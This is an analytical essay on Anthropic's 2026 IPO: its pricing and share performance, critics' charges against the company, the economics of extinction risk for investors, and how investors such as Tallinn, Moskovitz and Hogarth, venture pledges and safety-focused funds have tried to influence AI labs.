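On 18 November, Anthropic set the price at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to KGTV's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The sale of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

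The banks that ran the sale used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the offering to $93.5 billion. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC also bought a combined $26 billion of Class N shares at the same price. These companies make chips or rent out computing power, so some of that money may return to them as orders. Anthropic reported when the sales closed that they totaled $119.5 billion.

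The shares began trading on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, 17 percent above the $83 offer price. American share indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). On 24 November the shares fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). One analyst called this "the real price discovery", while three brokerages stayed positive (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). By 4 December the price had recovered to $91.88 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*), about 11 percent above the offer price.

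A price above the expected range shows that enough investors were willing to buy despite the warnings. It doesn't show whether they thought the warnings were false, or what they would have paid without them. The later price swings are even weaker evidence of the warnings' effect, because the warnings had been public for more than three weeks before trading began.

At least four venture firms stood to make ten times their money or more, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*. By a rough calculation, an investor in the March 2025 round, at a valuation of $61.5 billion, would have held shares worth about 18 times the original investment at the offer price, after allowing for the shares Anthropic sold in later rounds and in the offering.

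The firms had sold little of their stock. Existing shareholders supplied only 23.6 million of the 1,127 million shares in the public offering, or about 2 percent. This suggests confidence, but not necessarily about safety, since a firm that expected Anthropic to double in value would also have kept its shares, whatever it thought of the danger. Early shareholders also have limited control over when they sell. The company and its banks decide how many of their shares to include in an offering, and the shareholders usually have to agree not to sell the rest for several months afterward.

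Some investors had not expected Anthropic to become a serious business. Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, recalls thinking that OpenAI was mainly concerned with not ending the world, so a new lab that was more cautious and less commercial did not look like a promising investment. Hobart's scepticism came from an assumption that people who worry about catastrophe won't be good at selling things, not from a view about whether the danger was real.

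### The MisAnthropic Statement

On the day Anthropic set its offering price, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. The signatories say Anthropic uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

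Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the statement. In its own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center says only that it joined the coalition. The signatories included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about extinction for many years, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl also signed.

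The statement's signatories distrust Anthropic but disagree about nearly everything else in AI. Soares wants nobody to build superintelligence, so he sees a safety-minded lab that races towards it as part of the problem. Verdon wants AI to advance as fast as possible, so he sees a lab that asks for regulation as an obstacle. The signatories ask people to reject Anthropic's "attempt to amass power", which could mean stopping everyone or letting everyone compete. The range of signatories is an impressive sign of distrust, but it doesn't show that they agree about the danger.

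The nonprofit makes three more specific charges, and the evidence for them varies. The first is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, which fits Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. The second is that Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, a change its chief scientist had publicly defended. The third, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, is incomplete. Anthropic had also supported California's SB 53 and a stricter bill in Massachusetts. Hashim thought Anthropic's draft federal bill much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act, but Mowshowitz considers it stronger in some ways and weaker in others.

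In their introduction, the organisers also write that Anthropic "uniquely" portrays itself as a safety company. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is an obvious exception. Some signatories have commercial interests too. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals.

On the first day of trading, more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on self-improving AI. Among them was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler is reporting their opinions second-hand, but they are easy to understand. If self-improving AI is deadly, the danger comes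 from whoever builds it first, and good intentions may not help.

A spokesperson replied that Anthropic is trying to create a race to the top by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed. The success of the offering shows that a company with a safety mission can attract a great deal of money, but it doesn't show that the company is careful enough.

### Why extinction may not affect the choice of shares

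An investor could fully believe Anthropic's warnings of extinction and still buy its shares. Suppose share A is expected to pay 5 and share B is expected to pay 3. A 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that makes everything worthless lowers both expected payments by a tenth, so A is still better. But if A alone also has a 45 percent chance of failing without a catastrophe, its expected payment falls below B's.

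| | Share A | Share B |
|---|---|---|
| No danger | 5 | 3 |
| 10 percent chance that everything becomes worthless | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| The same, and A has a 45 percent chance of failing otherwise | About 2.5 | 2.7 |

A shared danger multiplies both payments by the same number, so it can't change which is larger, but a danger to only one company can. In this example, B becomes the better choice once A's own chance of failing passes 40 percent, whether the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 50 percent.

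An investor choosing between Anthropic and another company therefore has good reason to skip the sentence about humanity and study the rest of the 94 pages. The Pentagon dispute, the $895 billion of commitments and the uninsured lawsuits could ruin Anthropic without harming other companies. An AI accident that killed a thousand people should also affect the choice of shares more than human extinction, because it might bankrupt Anthropic while the stock market carried on.

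The rule has an exception when two companies pay at different times. Suppose A pays 5 in ten years and B pays 4.7 next year, both adjusted for ordinary interest. A is worth more if there is no risk of extinction, but with a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, A is worth about 4.52 and B about 4.65. Much of an AI company's value to investors comes from profit it may earn many years from now, so shared danger should count against it slightly more than against, say, a tobacco company that pays large dividends today.

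A person who expected the world to end soon might save less and spend more now, since they could still enjoy a holiday this year if the catastrophe came next year. But they would have no particular reason to avoid Anthropic's shares, because extinction would make cash and government bonds worthless too.

### Losses that shareholders don't bear

This reasoning covers only what the investor can lose. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose the money they paid for their shares but don't have to pay the company's debts. One consequence, which the legal scholar Steven Shavell described in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), is that someone who can't pay for all the harm they might do has too little reason to prevent it.

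Suppose a new model would add $200 billion to the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion, but has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that does $30 trillion of damage. Shareholders can expect to gain $198 billion and lose $15 billion, so they should want the company to release it. Everyone else can expect to lose $285 billion, because the company could pay for only the first $1.5 trillion of damage. Shareholders and everyone else together can expect to lose $102 billion from the release.

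Limited liability matters less for smaller accidents. A company worth $1.5 trillion could probably pay for $300 billion in damage, roughly the scale of the botnet attack that Amodei feared in September, if a court held it responsible. A lab worth $5 billion could pay less than 2 percent of that. In this respect, a giant listed company is safer than a startup because its shareholders have more to lose.

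No court would hear a case after human extinction, so the threat of a lawsuit can't deter a company from risking it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, and that AI companies be required to carry insurance. The extra damages would make companies pay in advance for the risk of harm too large for them to compensate. But the insurance requirement would be subject to the limit Anthropic describes in its prospectus, because insurers can't promise more money than they have.

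Several writers objected that the law provided warnings only to people buying shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues for a second kind of prospectus that would set out the dangers to the public. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) similarly argues that no one can pay to avoid the losses, even though investors can buy a share of the gains. These writers are criticizing the law more than Anthropic, since a prospectus is meant to protect people who buy shares.

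An investment can add a tiny amount to the investor's own risk of dying but cause much more expected harm across the whole population. Suppose the $119.5 billion raised in November increased the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. A person who bought $10,000 of the shares would have added less than 1 in 10 billion to their own chance of dying. Across 8 billion people, the same purchase would cause about two-thirds of a death on average.

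The tenth of a point is an invented figure, and people disagree about whether the purchase does harm or good. If Anthropic is right that a careful lab at the front makes everyone safer, the purchase would save lives. Someone who buys the shares later on the stock exchange pays another shareholder instead of the company, so their effect is probably smaller. Either way, the buyer's expected profit doesn't include the effect on other people, so an investor who cares only about returns will ignore it.

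### Whether markets price the end of the world

Even if the risk of extinction doesn't change which shares look best, it might raise interest rates. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 percent or more. If lenders came to believe it was 10 percent, they would see a risk of about 1 percent a year that nobody would be alive to repay them or to spend the money. Lenders who normally want 2 percent a year would then want about 3.1 percent.

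Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this idea in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). They pointed out that the prospect of great wealth should also raise interest rates, because people who expect to be rich soon have less reason to save. Long-term rates, adjusted for inflation, were low at the time, so the three concluded that markets expected neither a disaster from AI nor explosive growth within the next thirty years.

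In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields over shorter periods, around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if investors took each release as a sign of approaching doom or abundance. The fall is consistent with investors becoming less worried about extreme outcomes or expecting slower growth, but the sample of releases was small and many other factors affect bond prices.

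Some older evidence suggests that people respond to such fears. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), the economist Joel Slemrod found that Americans saved less when the Doomsday Clock, which atomic scientists use to express the danger of catastrophe, stood closer to midnight. Other things changed along with the clock, so fear may not have been the cause.

Low interest rates are also weak evidence that the danger is small. Traders who think a market underestimates the risk of extinction can profit only if others come to agree before it happens. Mistakes about extinction may therefore last longer than mistakes about next year's oil price, which traders can profit from correcting. All three studies also predate the warnings of September 2026.

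Anthropic's share price would be an even worse guide. Suppose a breakthrough doubled the profits shareholders could expect if all went well, but created a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. The shares should rise by about 80 percent (2 × 0.9 = 1.8), because the gain goes to shareholders while nearly all the harm falls on other people.

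## Investors who act on the risk: Tallinn, Moskovitz, Hogarth and voluntary commitments

A share price doesn't reflect most of the harm a company might do to other people, so investors who care about that harm have to act on it in some other way. A few have bought shares in labs they fear, hoping to make the labs more careful. Others have signed pledges about the startups they fund, or set up funds for companies that work on AI safety.

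### Buying shares in a lab one fears

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, was sceptical about AI risk until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Tallinn later invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups. He sat on the board of one of them, DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014. "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care," he says in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*.

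On this view, a worried investor buys shares that might otherwise go to someone who would push for faster releases. The investor may also get a board seat, or at least the founders' attention. If the lab does well, the investor's profits can pay for safety research. Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety.

A simple calculation can make the last part of the argument look very strong. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Tallinn guessed that the world spends about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and less than $1 billion on AI safety. If an investor puts $10 million into a lab and eventually gives away $1 billion, then by his estimates the investment equals 0.001% of one year's infrastructure spending, while the gift could double a year's spending on safety.

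That comparison makes the investor look too good, because money was much scarcer when Tallinn invested. In Anthropic's first round, $10 million would have been 8 percent of the total. The gift also comes late. Tallinn has acknowledged that he can't easily sell shares in private companies, and that his policy works less well if dangerous AI arrives soon. He invested in 2021, and Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly until November 2026. When a reader asked in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* whether he had a plan for giving the money away in time, Tallinn said he had none, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wasn't obvious what to spend it on.

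Paying for safety work out of a lab's profits also creates a conflict of interest. If a nonprofit's donors hold most of their wealth in Anthropic shares, a campaign to stop Anthropic could shrink the nonprofit's budget. This can influence staff even if nobody threatens them, since they can work out which conclusions would reduce their funding. The problem will grow if Anthropic's founders keep their promise to give away 80 percent of their wealth and much of it goes to AI safety. Tallinn's record is mildly reassuring, because he has helped fund some of the labs' critics, including the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race between AI developers can end in human extinction.

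### Does the money speed up the race?

Tallinn had doubts about Anthropic from the start. He told Semafor that it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might make everyone go faster. He discussed the investment with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares around the time he made it. He has since said that a world in which he had declined to invest doesn't look obviously better to him.

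Critics of such investments argue that a third lab near the frontier gives the other two a reason to hurry, and that money from an investor known for worrying about AI risk leads engineers to believe that working there is responsible. Wei Dai turned down the chance to invest, partly because he didn't want to signal approval and partly because he thought owning shares might bias what he thought and said about the company.

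Tallinn's main answer is that Anthropic would have found the money anyway. The evidence is mixed. Other groups that left OpenAI raised money from venture firms without much trouble, but most did so after ChatGPT had made the technology famous. Anjney Midha's story of 21 refusals suggests money was harder to find in 2021. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a history of OpenAI, concluded that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not pour money into ever larger models until ChatGPT came out. Money from sympathetic investors therefore probably sped up Anthropic more in 2021 than the same sum would have two years later.

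Investors who argue that someone else would have funded the lab also weaken their claim that they can influence it. If founders can replace an investor within a week, the investor's money hardly speeds up the lab, but the founders have little reason to do what the investor asks. An investor who is hard to replace has real bargaining power, but also more responsibility for what the lab does. Investors can avoid this trade-off only by offering something other than money. Tallinn thinks it is plausible, though unclear, that sympathetic investors helped Anthropic recruit its first employees. That help might have given him some leverage, but good recruits also speed up a lab.

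### What Tallinn's influence achieved

The clearest result was a seat on Anthropic's board. Tallinn didn't want it himself and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute who was then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser joined the board and stayed until 2024, but there is no public evidence of whether he changed any decisions.

Tallinn failed to win his biggest request, a six-month pause in training the labs' most powerful models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded, called for the pause in an open letter in March 2023. Anthropic didn't sign, and Jack Clark said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor, complaining that people at the labs were worried in private but avoided acting in public. He still considered Anthropic far more careful than any other lab he had seen, and said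 it had held back its first Claude model to deal with safety concerns. But he was no longer sure that anyone should be building such systems, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train them.

Three years later, Hsu asked Tallinn whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to restrict Mythos. "Not directly," Tallinn said, explaining that the board had grown, so each stakeholder had less of a voice, and that events moved too fast for someone who didn't live nearby to follow. He still welcomed the decision and hoped it would ease the pressure on other labs.

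Early investors usually lose influence as later rounds dilute their stakes. A lab needs its first backers most when its models are weakest. By the time the models might be dangerous, it can seek money from many other investors.

Tallinn may still have helped Anthropic's founders avoid some mistakes, since private advice leaves few traces. But they cared about safety before they took his money, so their caution is poor evidence of his influence. There is no public case of an investor talking them into a safer choice than the one they wanted to make, which would be better evidence. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause, and Constantin reports that Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn, signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe.

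People who agree on these facts can still disagree about the investment. Mowshowitz writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". If a careful, well-run lab can solve the remaining safety problems, helping such a lab get to the front was worth a good deal. If the problems are much harder, no lab can win the race safely, including the more conscientious one that Tallinn helped to fund.

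### Dustin Moskovitz's two attempts

Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, had already tried to influence a lab with a donation. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which he funds with his wife, Cari Tuna, gave OpenAI $30 million, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership rather than the money.

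Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. In 2023 she voted to fire Sam Altman, who returned within five days. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant may therefore have contributed indirectly to the decision by safety-minded directors to remove him.

Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more commercial, although he and Altman had other ties. According to Newsio, Altman had invested in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, and both men backed the same nuclear fusion startup in 2021. Newsio also reports that in May 2023 Moskovitz signed a Center for AI Safety statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He hadn't signed the letter asking for a pause, and at that point he seemed to want AI companies to take the danger seriously without stopping their work.

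At Anthropic he became a non-voting board observer. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times article about Moskovitz and Tuna's investment in the company. In early 2025 they moved their Anthropic shares, later worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling them. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Moskovitz said they had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier should slow down.

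Giving up billions of dollars is good evidence that Moskovitz didn't invest to make money. Some conflict of interest remains, because the nonprofit still gains when Anthropic's shares rise, and outsiders can't judge how it will use the money without knowing which nonprofit it is.

Moskovitz's statement also suggests that his influence over Anthropic was limited. He was one of its first investors, watched its board at work and is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits. Yet he asked the company through a newspaper to stop racing, presumably because asking in private hadn't worked. Dario Amodei could reply that he had called for a slower pace himself two months earlier. But Amodei wanted labs to agree on a slower pace together, while Moskovitz asked Anthropic to stop racing without making that a condition.

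### From shareholder to regulator's adviser

Ian Hogarth, a British entrepreneur and venture investor, had backed dozens of AI startups and owned a small stake in Anthropic. In April 2023 he published an essay in the Financial Times, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI*, in which he used his stake as an example of the problem. He wrote that Anthropic had assigned a large part of its staff to alignment but was caught in the same race as DeepMind and OpenAI.

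Hogarth said he would keep investing in startups that worked on safety or built AI for narrow purposes, and would stop funding companies that added to the race. He also wanted governments to regulate the leading labs and eventually bring their most dangerous research together in one secure institution modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory.

Two months later the British government chose him to lead a new AI taskforce with £100 million to spend. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build large general-purpose models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos in April 2026.

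Hogarth's work on the institute seems to have achieved more for one investor's effort than anything a shareholder has done in public. The institute can test models from competing labs and publish what it finds, whereas an investor who persuades a lab to test its models more carefully changes only that lab, and outsiders may never hear about it. But the institute relies on labs to give it access voluntarily and can't forbid a release. The CERN-like institution does not exist, and the race has sped up since Hogarth asked for it to slow down. Still, he and Tallinn, who had both owned shares in Anthropic, concluded in the same spring that governments would have to do what shareholders couldn't.

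### The pledge of November 2023

Other venture investors tried to act together. In October, Confino (2023) reported in *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use* that the US government was preparing a voluntary agreement with leading venture firms about the startups they fund. The group behind it was Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit co-founded by Hemant Taneja, head of the venture firm General Catalyst.

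The group launched its commitments on 14 November in San Francisco with Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary and a former venture capitalist. The biggest AI developers had already made promises to the White House, and Raimondo said in GovTech's *Tech leaders release AI safety principles with federal backing* that commitments were needed "throughout the ecosystem".

Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023) reported 35 investors among the signatories, while PYMNTS counted more than 40 venture firms. The difference may come partly from the 15 or so other companies that signed. The investors included General Catalyst, Bain Capital Ventures, Insight Partners, Lux Capital and SoftBank Investment Advisers. Credo AI, one of the other companies, sells software for managing AI risks and would gain if startups took the pledge seriously.

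Ben's Bites' *Responsible Innovation Lab*, a newsletter item, lists the five steps:

1. Get the whole organisation to support responsible AI.
2. Build trust by being transparent.
3. Forecast the risks and benefits of AI.
4. Audit and test products for safety.
5. Keep making improvements.

A longer protocol explained how to carry out the voluntary commitments. Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture coalition commitments encourage responsible AI development in absence of regulatory guidance*, a law firm's summary, describes both documents as guidance for founders and their funders. The commitments are sensible for a startup that uses AI to screen job applicants or read medical scans. They are much less relevant to catastrophic risk, because most startups build on models that somebody else trained, so a startup could follow all five steps without making the underlying model any safer.

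Even this was too much for some people in the industry. Ben's Bites reported that Taneja and the signatories were "getting roasted left and right", and that users of X joked about having a new list of investors to avoid. Voluntary pledges have a real weakness, because venture firms compete for founders. If the best founders dislike a pledge, a firm that signs may lose deals to one that doesn't. Suppose a firm expects a single missed winner to cost it $240 million, as in the example of the 20-company fund. Raising the chance of missing that winner by one percentage point costs $2.4 million on average, which is more than the fund's annual fee. A pledge could easily cost a firm that much if it changed how the firm invested.

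Nobody appears to have published evidence of whether the signatories kept their word. Useful evidence would include how many startups carried out audits, what the audits found, and any investments a firm turned down or changed because of them. Some firms kept working on the subject. Radical Ventures, a signatory that backs the Canadian model developer Cohere, wanted investors to examine AI risks before they invest. In *Underwriting Responsible AI*, Morris and Rosenberg argue that the industry needs a framework for this because venture capital funds so many of the advances. Outsiders can check a framework more easily than a promise of good intentions, but they would still need to see a firm use it.

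### Do venture firms check for harm?

A month after the pledge, Amnesty International USA and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre studied the ten largest venture funds that had invested in generative AI companies and the two startup accelerators most active in the field. They wrote to the firms and scored each one on its policies. Amnesty's *Digitally Divided* (2023) reports that funding for generative AI in the first half of that year was already more than five times the 2022 figure, so firms were making investment decisions quickly.

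| Of the 12 firms and accelerators | Number |
|---|---|
| Publicly commit to considering responsible technology when they invest | 3 |
| Explicitly commit to human rights | 1 |
| Say they check for human rights problems before investing | 1 |
| Help the companies they own with responsible technology | 1 |

The headline of Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* (2023) accuses the firms of ignoring a duty to protect human rights, but the numbers support a narrower claim, that few of them say publicly that they check for human rights risks. A firm might ask hard questions about a product without having a written policy, or have an excellent policy that its partners never read. Two of the 12 firms, General Catalyst and Insight Partners, had just signed the Responsible Innovation Labs pledge, which shows that a promise about AI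 may have little overlap with a promise about human rights.

An earlier Amnesty study, *Risky Business* (2021), covered 50 venture firms and three accelerators and found only one whose checks might meet the United Nations' standards for business. One in 12 is a higher proportion than one in 53, but this isn't evidence of progress because the samples and questions differed. Both studies concern harms such as discrimination and surveillance, so neither shows how many investors ask whether a lab could lose control of its models.

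Lack of time is a poor reason for venture firms not to ask about possible harms, since a day spent on the question would add about 7 percent to the 118 hours that Gompers and his colleagues found the average firm spends investigating a company. Tallinn has pointed out a stronger reason for firms to avoid the subject. Investors rarely meet a startup that might do the world more harm than good, so they find it hard to believe that AI companies could be an exception, and a venture firm that admits it isn't sure whether they are will find it harder to raise money.

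Limited partners could change that. Pension funds, for example, have good reason to ask about dangers to the whole economy, and a venture firm that needs their money for its next fund would have to answer. Project Liberty's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* describes a later effort to give investors practical ways to assess AI companies. The organisation developed these with two groups of venture investors, ReframeVenture and ImpactVC, and they discussed the work at a summit where the participants represented more than $4 trillion of capital. That figure appears to count everything the participants manage, including money that will never go into AI startups.

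### Which safety work can earn a venture return?

Some investors follow Hogarth's rule and look for startups that make AI safer. Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator, launched the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund in 2025. It offers startups $100,000 each at a valuation of up to $10 million, which buys about 1 percent of the company.

Larger firms have also invested when they saw a bigger market. Sequoia and Redpoint led an $80 million investment in Irregular, which tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks and how well the models resist them. Menlo Ventures led a $50 million round for Goodfire, which studies what happens inside neural networks, and Anthropic invested too.

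A startup in this field can earn a small fund a large return without becoming enormous. In 2025 the software company F5 agreed to buy CalypsoAI, which protects companies' AI systems from attack, for $180 million. Suppose Ralston's fund owned 1 percent of a similar company, and later rounds halved its stake. It would receive $900,000, nine times its $100,000 investment. A $750 million fund with a 20 percent stake would receive $36 million from the same sale, less than 5 percent of what it had raised, and would need more than 60 such sales to triple its money. Large venture firms can therefore ignore useful safety companies because the returns are too small for them, whatever their views on AI.

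Safety work can earn a return when the customer would otherwise suffer the harm. A bank will pay to stop criminals from tricking its chatbot into revealing account details. A lab may pay to learn why its model behaves strangely, since the answer could also help it build a better product. This overlap between safety and commercial value attracts investors, but it means some of what they fund as safety work will also make AI more capable.

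Independent evaluation is harder to run as a business. Labs are the obvious customers, and an evaluator that depends on a handful of them may hesitate to fail a model. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. A law requiring regular outside tests, like the bill Anthropic supported in Massachusetts, would create many more customers. It would also give investors in testing companies a financial reason to lobby for regulation, so their warnings would deserve the same scrutiny as Andreessen's reassurances.

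Some of the most important work has no paying customer. A researcher who finds a reliable way to keep AI under control would do the most good by giving it to every lab, but a startup that gave away its only discovery would have nothing to sell. The same goes for advising governments, or for showing that a line of research is too dangerous to pursue. Donors have to pay for most of this work. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million in grants for technical safety research, with no shares in return.
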